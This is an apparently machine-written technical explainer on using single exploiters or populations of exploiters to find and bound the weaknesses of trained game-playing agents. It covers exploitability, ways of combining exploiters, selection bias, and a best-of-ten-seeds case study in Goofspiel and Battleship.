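# Diverse populations of exploiters versus a single exploiter for finding the weaknesses of trained agents

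## What an exploiter measures, and why train more than one

An exploiter is an agent trained to beat one opponent, the target agent, which stays fixed during the training. Researchers use exploiters to find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. A game-playing program can win nearly every match against its usual opponents and still have a weakness that an unusual opponent could exploit. Even Go programs stronger than any human player have lost to exploiters. The simplest test trains a single exploiter per target. Training a population of different exploiters takes more compute, but researchers hope it will find a bigger win against the target or a wider range of weaknesses. Distinguishing these two benefits takes a little game theory.

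### Values, best responses and exploitability

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available move, given everything the agent has observed so far. In poker, a policy can depend on the player's own cards and the betting, but not on cards the player cannot see. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses, so one number describes the result for both. The function u(π₁, π₂) gives player 1's average winnings when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂.

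John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a value, v. Player 1 has a policy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and player 2 has a policy that keeps player 1's average at or below v. Any such pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, but a game that favours one player, such as the one who moves first, has a nonzero value.

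A best response to a fixed policy is whatever policy wins the most against it. The exploitability of a target in seat 2 is what its best response wins, less the value of the game:

exploitability(π₂) = max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂) − v

This figure is never negative, because the best opponent can always get at least v. It is zero when the target concedes no more than perfect play would.

Many programs play both seats, and for these researchers often report NashConv, the sum of the two exploitabilities. With BR(π) standing for the best response to π, the sum is

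NashConv = [u(BR(π₂), π₂) − v] + [v − u(π₁, BR(π₁))] = u(BR(π₂), π₂) − u(π₁, BR(π₁))

which is the form that Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use. The value cancels, and that is convenient, because computing it is in general as hard as solving the game. Some papers report the average over the two seats instead of the sum and call that exploitability, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, do. The same agent can thus get figures that differ by a factor of two.

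### A worked example

Suppose a target plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock 50 percent of the time, paper 25 percent and scissors 25 percent, and a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent that always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. No mixture of the three can average more than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response and the target's exploitability is exactly 0.25. If the same policy plays both seats, its NashConv is 0.50.

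Suppose an exploiter has only half learned this. It plays paper 60 percent of the time and the other two moves 20 percent each, so it earns 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.10. Treating that as the target's exploitability would understate it by more than half. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, expresses such results as a fraction of what a best response would earn, which here would be 40 percent. An exploiter that had settled on rock would earn nothing, and the target would look unexploitable.

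An exploiter that played each move a third of the time would do the same. That is the equilibrium policy, which nobody can beat, but it only breaks even against any target, including this one. Being hard to beat is a different skill from exploiting opponents, which is one reason results from ordinary matches between strong agents are such weak evidence about exploitability.

Current language models also make lopsided choices of this sort. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six of them a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In equilibrium, the matching player picks each option half the time, however large its own prizes are. With one of those prizes raised to eight times the base amount, the models picked the option that carried it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when they reasoned before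 answering. An opponent that knew this could earn nearly two base prizes a game, compared with one and a half against equilibrium play. Foster's game is not zero-sum, so the difference is not strictly exploitability, though the opponent profits in the same way.

### From best response to trained exploiter

Nobody can work out the best response to a large neural network by hand, but machine learning is well suited to finding it if the network is frozen. When two agents learn at once, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A frozen target is instead part of the exploiter's environment, because it responds to each situation with fixed probabilities. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the target's policy as part of the rules that carry the game from one state to the next. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem for reinforcement learning,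 in which an agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. Here the reward is the exploiter's winnings, so the optimal policy is the best response to the target.

The target's designers only need to let the exploiter play against it. Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots without access to their networks' weights, using less than 3 percent of the training steps used to train the robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The exploiter, playing the blocker, won 86 percent of episodes without ever standing up, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary opponent.

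What training delivers is some policy e, which may or may not be the best response. Because the maximum in the definition runs over every policy, e included,

u(e, π₂) − v ≤ exploitability(π₂)

for any exploiter that keeps to the rules and sees only what a player may see. This is why a trained exploiter gives a lower bound. If it wins 0.10 a round, the target is exploitable by at least 0.10. If it wins nothing, the true figure could be anything from zero upwards.

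The inequality concerns true average winnings, and a short match can overstate an exploiter's winnings. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the two-player game, a trained exploiter won about $12 per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of $3 over 1,000 hands. Elite human players won $4 per 100 hands, but over only 100 hands and with a standard error of $10, so their result is compatible with no edge. A larger exploiter network, with hidden layers four times the size, scored no higher than the first. This is mild evidence that the bound is close to the true value, although two networks that learn by the same method may well miss the same exploit.

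One check for a failed search takes little compute. Holeček and Lisý point out that an exploiter has plainly not trained for long enough if it does worse against the target than the target does against itself. Passing this check does not show that the bound is close to the true value.

### Learned best responses in large games

There is little reason to settle for a bound when exploitability can be computed exactly. Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes the exact value in under two minutes for five games with millions of distinct situations a player can face. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, with around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, is too large for exact computation. For games of that size, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general method for learning the best response. The paper remains a useful early reference because it also tested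 the method where the right answer was known.

Their exploiter combined a neural network with tree search, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. At each decision it sampled the hidden cards the target might hold, weighted by how likely they were given the target's policy, and played out many continuations before choosing a move. The network then trained on the search results and on who won.

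In Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards, the neural-network version found 86 percent of the true NashConv of a player that moves at random. In hold'em with a restricted set of bets, it found 99 percent against the random player but only 69 percent against a player that always calls. Local best response, an older poker-specific method, found 65 percent against the random player and 99 percent against the caller. It does well against the caller because it looks ahead on the assumption that the opponent will just call. Either method alone would have badly understated how exploitable one of the two targets was, but the better result for each target is within about one percent of the truth.

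In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent saved early in training, after 50,000 batches of data, but failed to beat versions saved at 100,000 batches or later. Timbers and colleagues suspected that it never won a game against these later versions and so never received a reward to learn from. The later versions were stronger, but the exploiter's failure doesn't set an upper limit on how exploitable they were.

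The same paper points out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The researchers suggested also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. In Go, their exploiter always ended up winning, by steering games into final positions that the target scored wrongly, but it took considerably longer when the target searched more before each move. Training time is a rough gauge, since a different exploiter might have found the trick sooner, but it distinguishes between agents with the same exploitability.

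### Two reasons for a population

One reason to train several exploiters is that a single run may miss the best exploit, though several runs may miss it too. Gleave and colleagues trained five exploiters per target, differing only in random seed, and kept the best. In simulated sumo wrestling, the best exploiters won 62 and 45 percent of games against two of the three targets. Ordinary opponents that had not been trained to exploit those targets won more often, so they gave the tightest available bound on how exploitable the targets were.

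The other reason to train more than one exploiter is that, even if every run succeeds, a single exploiter can miss weaknesses. A chess program might fall for two unrelated opening traps. An exploiter that has learned the first trap wins every game, so it gets no extra reward for finding the second. The exploitability figure is then exactly right, but a developer who fixes only the first fault will ship a program that still has the other. Poker is a little different, because a best response profits from every mistake it encounters. But it avoids situations where the target's mistakes would earn it less, and its winnings are a single total that isn't broken down by mistake.

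Where the bound is already high, the second reason for training more than one exploiter matters more. In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters beat fighting-game agents from four training methods between 88 and 97 percent of the time. A better exploiter could raise those rates by only a few points, but developers could learn a good deal from a record of the different ways of winning. Repeating the same training may not be enough to produce that record. *AED* (2025), a study of driving policies, reports that repeated runs with one handcrafted reward typically found only one or two types of failure, even with a new random seed each time.

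Populations are expensive, since every member is a full training run. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training an agent for one of the larger games took under 4 hours, and estimating its exploitability took up to 12. It therefore matters how the extra exploiters differ. Researchers have several ways to arrange it:

- Random seed: repeat the same training from different random initial weights, as Gleave and colleagues did.
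- Algorithm: use different learning or search methods, whose blind spots may not coincide, as with the two poker methods above.
- Starting point: begin from different existing agents. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an exploiter that started as a copy of its target.
- Reward: pay for different kinds of harm. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), different reward weights led attackers to make a four-legged robot fall, collide with itself or overload a motor.
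- Novelty pressure: add a reward for behaviour or situations that earlier exploiters have not reached.
- Patched target: retrain the target against the first exploiter, then train a second exploiter against the repaired version.

Gleave and colleagues tried the last of these, and the new exploiter won by physically getting in the target's way, whereas the old one had relied on strange postures. The new exploiter's winnings are a bound only for the repaired target, so they can't be combined with results against the original until the new exploiter has played the original too. An exploiter trained with a novelty reward may pass up winnings to earn points for being different. Each of these methods may tighten the bound, lengthen the list of known weaknesses, or do both.

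## How results from several exploiters can be combined

Suppose a researcher has trained K exploiters against the same frozen target and knows the true average winnings of each, u₁, …, u_K. Real experiments only estimate these values, which causes problems later. The researcher can report the highest value, average them, or combine the exploiters into a new player. These options can give very different lower bounds on the target's exploitability, and one tempting way of counting wins gives no bound.

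### Maximum, average and mixture

No exploiter can earn more than the best response, so the highest of the K totals can't exceed it either. That maximum, minus the value of the game, is the tightest lower bound on exploitability that can be obtained from the separate totals. Adding an exploiter can raise the bound but never lower it. Gleave and colleagues used the maximum when they kept the best of five seeds, and researchers testing card-game agents have kept the best of ten.

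The average is also a valid bound, but a loose one. If four exploiters earn nothing from the rock-paper-scissors target described earlier and a fifth earns 0.25 by always playing paper, the average is 0.05. Adding a sixth exploiter that earns nothing would cut the average to about 0.04, although the target hasn't changed. An average over seeds describes the method used to train the exploiters, because it estimates what one more run would earn.

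A fixed random mixture is a player that draws one exploiter at the start of each game, with set probabilities w₁ to w_K, and follows it to the end. Rudolph and colleagues describe two classic methods for solving games, fictitious play and double oracle, that build their players this way. The mixture's winnings are

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_K u_K

which is a weighted average of the members' winnings, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Mixing is useful against an opponent that adapts, because it makes a player harder to predict. A frozen target never adapts, so an exploiter gains nothing from being unpredictable.

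This result depends on drawing the exploiter once per game. A player that redraws before every move can reach positions that no single member would reach alone, and it may do better or worse than all of them.

### Switching between exploiters

A player that looks at the game before choosing an exploiter can do better than any mixture. Imagine that each game begins in one of several situations s, which arise with probabilities p(s), and let u_k(s) be what exploiter k earns on average in situation s. A switching exploiter observes the situation and then plays as whichever member does best there. Its winnings satisfy

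Σ p(s) × [max over k of u_k(s)] ≥ max over k of [Σ p(s) × u_k(s)]

where the right-hand side is the total of the best single exploiter. The inequality holds because the best result in each situation is at least as good as any one exploiter's result there. The two sides are equal only when a single exploiter is best, or ties for best, in every situation that can arise. The switching exploiter is itself a legal player, so its true winnings give a lower bound like any other exploiter's.

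Suppose a game starts from opening A or opening B, chosen at random with equal probability, and each player gets half the wins when both play perfectly. Exploiter 1 has learned to beat the target in opening A, and exploiter 2 has learned to beat it in opening B.

| Player | Wins in opening A | Wins in opening B | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Exploiter 2 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
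| Even mixture | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Switching exploiter | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Either exploiter alone, or any weighted mixture of the two, shows that the target is exploitable by at least 15 percentage points. The switching exploiter raises this lower bound to 40 points without further training.

If the rules instead let the exploiter choose the opening, exploiter 1 always picks A, exploiter 2 always picks B, and each wins 90 percent of its games. A player that can switch between them still wins 90 percent, so the second weakness is real but does not improve the bound.

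If the target chooses the opening, the calculation is the same as for chance, because a frozen target chooses with fixed probabilities. Suppose it opens with A in 80 percent of games. Exploiter 1 then wins 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent overall, and using exploiter 2 in the other games raises this to 90. The gain falls from 25 points to 10 because the second weakness comes up less often. Separate weaknesses add to the bound only where chance or the target decides which situation arises, and only in proportion to how often each situation does. In many games, the exploiter shares control over this. In poker, for example, chance deals the cards, but the exploiter's bets also help decide which situations follow.

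A single exploiter could in principle have won 90 percent in both openings, since it sees which opening it is in. A true best response does at least as well as any exploiter that switches between strategies. So when switching does better than every member of a population, each member's training must have failed to learn something. As far as the bound is concerned, a population compensates for imperfect training, and training one exploiter for longer might do the same.

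### What a switching exploiter may use

A player that switches between exploiters must base each switch only on what it can observe at that point in the game. For example, a target that chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability can't be beaten on average, so three exploiters that always play rock, always paper and always scissors each break even against it. If a researcher sorts the rounds afterwards by the target's move and takes the best exploiter's result for each move, the combined result is a win in every round. No legal player could achieve this, because it would have to see the target's move before choosing its own. Sorting poker hands by the target's hidden cards causes the same error, but it is harder to notice.

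Counting a game as won if any exploiter won it also makes the mistake of choosing between exploiters after seeing the result. Two exploiters that each win half their games at random, independently of each other, produce at least one win in 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent of paired games. With ten exploiters the figure is 99.9 percent, even though the target may be playing perfectly.

A count of this kind is meaningful where the rules allow retries, because an attacker who has ten attempts and needs one success cares about the chance that at least one works. But a population should have to outperform a single exploiter that also makes ten attempts.

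Sometimes it is fair to try every member of a population before choosing one. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for a steel rolling mill, which squeezes hot slabs to a set thickness. For each new job, a simulator can run every controller in advance, and the operator keeps the best result. A small portfolio chosen this way outperformed the best single controller, including on jobs not used to build the portfolio. Switching between controllers is legitimate here because the job is known before the choice and the simulation doesn't reveal a future random outcome. An exploiter in a game of chance can't preview the next card.

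Siboni and colleagues built their portfolio by repeatedly adding the controller that most improved the combined score. The second controller they chose was the one that best covered the jobs the first did badly, which needn't be the second best on average. The same procedure would suit a researcher deciding which of fifty exploiters to keep, because ranking them by total winnings could easily select several that use the same trick.

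### Acting on the best of several value functions

In the opening example, the player chooses an exploiter once, at the start, but it can also choose again at every move. This requires a value function for each exploiter, V_k(s), which is the average amount that exploiter k would earn if it played from situation s to the end. Many training methods learn an estimate of this function anyway.

Several exploiters can be combined into one player that, at each move, copies the exploiter with the highest value in the current situation. If the values are exact, the combined player does at least as well as every exploiter, from every situation. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) analysed this rule, which *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) calls max-following.

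The proof considers one move at a time. Suppose member 1 has the highest value in the current situation s. Following it to the end would earn the player V₁(s) on average. Instead, the player follows member 1 for one move and then compares the values again. It switches only if another member has a higher value in the new situation, and otherwise stays with member 1. Repeating this argument up to the last move shows that the player earns at least V₁(s) on average.

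Switching between exploiters during an episode can achieve results that none of them achieves alone. Cheng and colleagues give an example of a small decision tree with two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Each policy earns 1/2 alone, but switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1. Choosing a single policy by its overall score would earn only 1/2, since the two scores are equal.

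*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses generalised policy improvement, which is closely related to max-following but compares individual actions. Q_k(s, a) is what member k would earn on average by taking action a in situation s and then playing as usual. The combined player takes the action with the highest Q under any member. If the values are exact, it does at least as well as every member, as max-following does. It can also improve on a population of one by taking an action that its only member would not have chosen, whereas max-following would copy that member.

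The guarantee is weaker when the values are estimated. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined player falls short of the best member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01, the permitted shortfall is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing in a game scored from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, where scores can't differ by more than 2.

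Exact values don't guarantee that the combined player is a best response either. Hussing and colleagues construct a case where max-following takes a tiny immediate reward and misses a large one. Reaching the large reward requires several members acting in turn, and none can get there alone, so each member's value for that route is zero. In another of their examples, arbitrarily small errors at the first step reduce the combined player's reward from nearly the maximum to zero. In their experiments with simulated robot arms, though, the combined policy did at least as well as its better member on every task, and it succeeded on some tasks where neither member did.

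Hussing and colleagues leave hidden information to future work, and the basic theorems assume that the player sees the full state of the game. The theorems can still apply to an exploiter in a card game if "situation" means everything the exploiter has observed so far, because a frozen target's behaviour is then part of the uncertainty about what comes next. The value estimates must rest on those same observations, so a value network that was also given the target's cards during training can't be used to decide when to switch.

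The combined player can be used to bound exploitability even if none of these guarantees holds. It is a legal exploiter as long as it uses only the information available to it, even if its value estimates are poor. A researcher can play it against the target, measure its winnings and add it to the population. If it wins less than the best existing exploiter, the maximum over the population does not change.

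### Many short runs or one long one

A simple model of how the maximum rises with more runs treats each run's true winnings as a random draw from a normal distribution. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the expected highest of several such draws in a table that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The expected maximum is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for three draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If exploiters earn 10 points on average with a standard deviation of 4, the best of three should earn about 13.4, the best of five 14.6 and the best of ten 16.2. The first three runs therefore raise the expected maximum about 3.4 points above the average, and the next seven add about 2.8.

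The model assumes that the runs are independent and that their results follow a bell curve. Results often don't follow a bell curve when training has to find a rare trick. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle where a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. In 138 of 210 reinforcement-learning runs, the language model learned none of the nine versions of this rule. It learned all nine in 53 runs and only some of them in the other 19.

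With results like these, the value of extra runs depends on the chance q that a single run succeeds. At least one of K independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. At one difficulty level in the puzzle experiment, a third of the runs succeeded. At that rate, three runs would have a 70 percent chance of at least one success, and ten would have a 98 percent chance. When the starting models used the right tool even more rarely, all 90 runs failed, and another ten of the same length would have had little point. But with four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. The researchers could predict a run's chance of success before training from the number of groups of attempts in which they expected the right action to win at least once. With about 35 such groups, a run was as likely to succeed as to fail.

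This resembles the problem with the chess exploiter in the last section, which Timbers and colleagues suspected had never won a game to learn from. Ten short runs may all stop before the first win if wins are very rare, but fresh starts are a better use of the same compute when runs find something early and then keep repeating it. Similarly, *SEAR* (2026), a study of language-model agents that develop robot policies, found that on a fixed budget, the value of splitting the time into shorter attempts depended on how long the model took to reach its first success.

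Siboni and colleagues examined the trade-off between many short searches and fewer long ones across 52 searches for steel-mill controllers. For a given total budget, searches of 10 to 20 rounds of revision did best because later revisions build on earlier ones, even though half of the searches found their best controller within four rounds. One-round searches did much worse, and 30-round searches wasted effort.

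A researcher can't know the best run length for a new problem in advance. The Luby schedule, a standard method from computer science, mixes lengths in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that most runs are short and a few are long. With a unit of five rounds, Siboni and colleagues estimated that the schedule would need 1.1 to 1.8 times as many rounds to reach a given score as restarting at the ideal length. These were searches for good controllers, so 10 or 20 rounds may not be right for exploiters, but the schedule is a sensible hedge when the time to a first win is unknown. To judge whether a population helps, ten exploiters should be compared with one exploiter trained for ten times as long, but most experiments compare them with one trained for the same time as each member.

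### The winner's curse

The discussion so far has assumed that each exploiter's true winnings are known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of games, and the highest estimate tends to be too high because of luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Smith and Winkler call the version that affects decisions the optimizer's curse.

Suppose ten exploiters each have a true win rate of 50 percent, the value of the game, and each plays 1,000 games against the target. The standard error of each estimated win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 52.4 percent. A researcher who reported the extra 2.4 points as a lower bound on exploitability would be claiming a weakness in a target that may have none. With only 100 games each, the highest estimate would on average be 7.7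 points too high.

The figure 1.54 has appeared twice, with very different meanings. The best of ten exploiters really is better than the average if their true winnings vary, but if only the measurements vary, the apparent improvement is measurement error. In that case the measured maximum still rises as exploiters are added, even if none of them has learned anything new. The spread in a set of reported scores combines both kinds of variation, and one score per seed isn't enough to separate them.

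The bias shrinks when one exploiter is clearly better than the rest, since that exploiter will usually be chosen. A simulation error made Smith and Winkler's original paper overstate how quickly the bias shrinks. For three options, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the bias from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors when the true values lie one standard error apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they lie two standard errors apart.

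Correlated errors reduce the bias that comes from choosing the exploiter with the highest score. If every exploiter plays the target from the same deals, lucky cards raise all their scores together and have less influence on which one scores highest. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be high or low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always agree, the figure is 50 percent and the bias disappears. Shared deals remove the bias from choosing, but the scores still depend on the luck of the deals.

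The reliable way to avoid selection bias is to choose the best exploiter on one set of games and then measure it on fresh games. The fresh games had no influence on the choice, so the exploiter's average score on them is unbiased. That average still has a standard error, so a cautious researcher would report the lower end of a confidence interval as the lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Only the chosen exploiter has to play again, so this usually takes little compute compared with training.

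Testing on fresh games is even more important when the combined exploiter switches between exploiters according to the starting position. A researcher who picks the best of five exploiters in each of 200 starting positions makes 200 choices, each based on a small share of the games. Any of these choices can favour an exploiter that scored well by luck, and together these errors can make exploiters look like specialists when they are not.

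### Specialists or luck?

In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured how large this illusion can be. They trained five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from the same base model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each model then answered 240 test problems 16 times.

They counted a model as covering a problem if its chance of answering correctly was at least 10 percent, which in practice meant at least two correct answers out of 16. An imaginary selector that used the best model for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the test than the best single model did. On its face, this suggests that the five models had learned to solve different problems.

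To check whether specialization explained the gap, the researchers pooled the 80 answers to each problem and randomly divided them into five new groups of 16. This preserves each problem's difficulty but removes any link between an answer and the model that gave it. The new groups can't contain specialists, yet they showed an average gap of 9.6 points. The real gap was within the range that chance produces fairly often (p = 0.074). A stricter test, which also kept each model's total score fixed in case one model was better overall, gave a similar result.

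The researchers also chose the best model for each problem using eight of its answers, then scored that model on its other eight. This reduced the gap to 2.0 points. When they collected 64 new answers per model, the unadjusted gap fell to 5.8 points, and reshuffling reproduced 4.7 of those points.

Small differences between the models may still have been real. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, the tests detected it only half the time with 16 answers per problem, and 90 percent of the time with 64. But the researchers could not make use of the apparent differences. A selector has to guess which model to use from the problem alone. To beat the best single model, it had to choose a suitable model more than 51.8 percent of the time on the problems where the five models disagreed about coverage. Of three selectors that read the text, one did so 58.9 percent of the time, but its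 gain of 1.7 points was too small to distinguish from zero. The other two fell short of the threshold.

Real specialists appeared when the researchers changed the training. They trained some models on geometry and others on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. With the original light training, a pair of these models showed a gap of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 from reshuffling. A stronger recipe included three times as many training steps and, for the geometry models, three times as many problems. The gap was then 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from reshuffling, and none of 2,000 reshuffles matched it. Each model now had the higher average score on its own kind of problem. Even so, sending problems to the model trained on that kind brought no gain at the 10 percent threshold. There were some gains at the 70 percent threshold, where the specialists differed more, but only one of 36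 comparisons was clearly above zero.

This test does not depend on images or language, so it can also be applied to exploiters. Starting positions replace problems, games replace answers, and the switching exploiter replaces the selector. A researcher could have five exploiters each play 64 games from each of 200 positions, shuffle the results among the exploiters within each position, and see how much of the apparent gain from switching remains. The researcher can measure average winnings instead of the share of positions covered, and should do so if the aim is a tighter bound. Using half the games to choose an exploiter for each position and the other half to score it then gives a fair estimate of what switching would earn.

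The result applies to the actual game only if the exploiter can tell which position it is in and the positions occur as often as they do in that game. Otherwise, it describes a game in which the researcher picks the openings. It is not yet known how often exploiters that differ only by seed are specialists, because the five models here were trained to give correct answers and had no opponent to beat. The finding is still a good reason to doubt claims of specialisation based on picking the best exploiter for each position after the games are over.

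### Counting weaknesses

A population that doesn't raise the bound can still be useful if it finds more of the target's weaknesses. Researchers often call this coverage, which can mean either the number of distinct weaknesses the population has found or the share of a defined set of situations in which it beats the target. Cakiroglu and colleagues use the second meaning, and their situations are problems.

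Coverage doesn't combine the way winnings do. In the two-opening game, suppose a player covers an opening by winning at least 60 percent of games there. Exploiter 1 covers opening A and exploiter 2 covers opening B. An even mixture of the two wins 65 percent in each opening and so covers both, although its overall winnings are no higher than theirs. At a threshold of 70 percent, the mixture would cover neither opening, while each exploiter would still cover one. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if any member of an even mixture of M members covers a situation at M times a given threshold, the mixture covers that situation at the threshold itself.

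Counting distinct weaknesses is harder, because someone has to decide when two exploits are the same. The oldest method is to watch the games, which lets a person tell a robot that wins by adopting strange postures from one that wins by standing in the way. But exploits that look different may rely on the same fault. The Go exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained won by reaching final positions that the target scored wrongly. Thousands of different boards could show this error, and an observer would need to understand the target's rules to see it. Two observers may also group the same games differently.

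Researchers can group exploits automatically by using behaviour cells. They choose a few measurable features of a game, such as its length or where on the field the target lost the ball, and divide each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and they count the cells in which an exploiter has succeeded. Some methods keep an archive with one exploit per cell. The count is repeatable, but it depends on the grid. Two features with ten ranges each make 100 cells, and halving the width of each range makes 400. A single trick that works anywhere on the field could fill a large share of them.

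The patch test checks whether two exploits have the same cause. The researcher retrains the target until one exploit stops working, then tries the other. If the second exploit still works, the two probably depend on different faults, and if it fails, they may have shared one. Neither result is conclusive. A narrow repair might block one sequence of moves without fixing the underlying mistake, so a close variant of the same exploit still works. Heavy retraining might change the target so much that unrelated exploits also fail. The order of repairs can matter too, because fixing a general fault may remove a special case of it, while fixing the special case leaves the general fault in place. An exploit that fails after the repair might also work again after a little more training.

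People can disagree about how many weaknesses any of these methods has found. The rock-paper-scissors target from the last section plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. Those same probabilities could be counted as one weakness, too much rock, or as two, too little paper and too little scissors. Researchers can therefore compare counts between populations only if they judge them by the same rule, such as the same grid of cells or the same retraining procedure, and fix that rule before they see the results.

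## Card games and Battleship: the best of ten seeds

The simplest way to build a population is to train the same exploiter several times with different random seeds. Holeček and Lisý did this to test NashDreamer, a method in which agents learn a model of a game and then practise inside it. Two of their games were too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so they trained ten exploiters for each seat and kept the best. They also published the average over the same ten, so readers can see what the repeats added.

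### The two games

Goofspiel is a bidding game. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to 13, and 13 prize cards come up one at a time in random order. For each prize, both players choose a card at the same time, and the higher card wins. If they tie, nobody gets the prize. In the version that Holeček and Lisý used, players learn who won each round but not which card the opponent played, so they have to guess which cards the opponent still holds.

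In this version of Battleship, each player secretly places three ships on a 5×5 grid, two covering two squares each and one covering three. Both players then fire at the same time each round and learn only whether they hit.

Predictable play is a weakness in both games. If a target always hides its ships in the same corner, or always plays its 13 on the biggest prize, an exploiter can learn to exploit that habit.

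### Ten exploiters per seat

The targets came from five training methods. Two were existing algorithms, magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD), which both push self-play towards an equilibrium. Two more ran these algorithms inside NashDreamer, and the fifth was RNaD with a replay buffer, which reuses stored games. Holeček and Lisý trained ten agents with each method and tested every agent after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Each test used ten exploiters in each of two seats, for a total of 3,000 exploiters per game.

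Each exploiter was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes small changes to the policy. Training lasted 3,000 steps, with a batch of 64 games per step, and each exploiter was then scored over 100,000 games against the target. The researchers added the highest scores from the two seats to get a lower bound on the target's NashConv. The two scores can come from different exploiters because a player knows its seat before the first move.

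The exploiters trained for only a tenth as long as the most experienced targets. Holeček and Lisý argue that this is enough because beating a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. They also trained the exploiters without the bonus for unpredictable play that the MMD agents had received. That bonus keeps a learner trying new actions, so a run without it may settle on the first strategy that works, which would make the choice of seed matter more.

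The ten exploiters for one seat train for 30,000 steps in total, as many as the target itself. The study doesn't compare them with one exploiter trained for that long.

### What the repeats added

The table gives the bounds on NashConv for targets trained for 30,000 steps. Each figure is an average over ten targets, and a lower figure means the exploiters won less.

| Target's training method | Goofspiel, mean of ten | Goofspiel, best of ten | Gain | Battleship, mean of ten | Battleship, best of ten | Gain |
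|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.684 | 0.732 | 7% | 0.831 | 1.022 | 23% |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.708 | 0.763 | 8% | 0.612 | 0.817 | 33% |
| RNaD | 0.279 | 0.356 | 28% | 0.937 | 1.155 | 23% |
| RNaD with replay | 0.434 | 0.499 | 15% | 1.007 | 1.223 | 21% |
| NashDreamer with RNaD | 0.093 | 0.168 | 81% | 0.912 | 1.169 | 28% |

In Goofspiel, taking the best of ten seeds raised the bound by 0.048 to 0.077 for every method. The percentage increases vary much more because the bounds differ. An increase of this size is small for a target with a bound of 0.7 but nearly doubles a bound of 0.09. A researcher who trains a single exploiter therefore risks the largest relative error on the strongest targets.

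In Battleship the gains were about three times as large, and they grew as the targets trained. For MMD, the best seed was 0.104 above the average at 10,000 steps, 0.175 at 20,000 and 0.191 at 30,000, and the gains also grew for the other four methods. Perhaps any seed can find the blunders of a poorly trained agent, but some seeds miss the mistakes that remain after longer training.

Luck in the scoring can explain very little of this. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the standard error over 100,000 games is at most about 0.003. Even if all ten exploiters were equally good, the winner's curse could add no more than about 0.01 to the two seats' combined score.

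More than ten seeds would probably have increased the gain, and there is no sign that the best of ten reached the best response. If exploiters' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three would have given a little over half the improvement that the best of ten gave, and the best of a hundred would raise the MMD figure in Battleship from 1.02 to about 1.14. That last number is only a rough guide, because a bell curve leaves out the upper limit on scores in a real game.

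### Does the ranking change?

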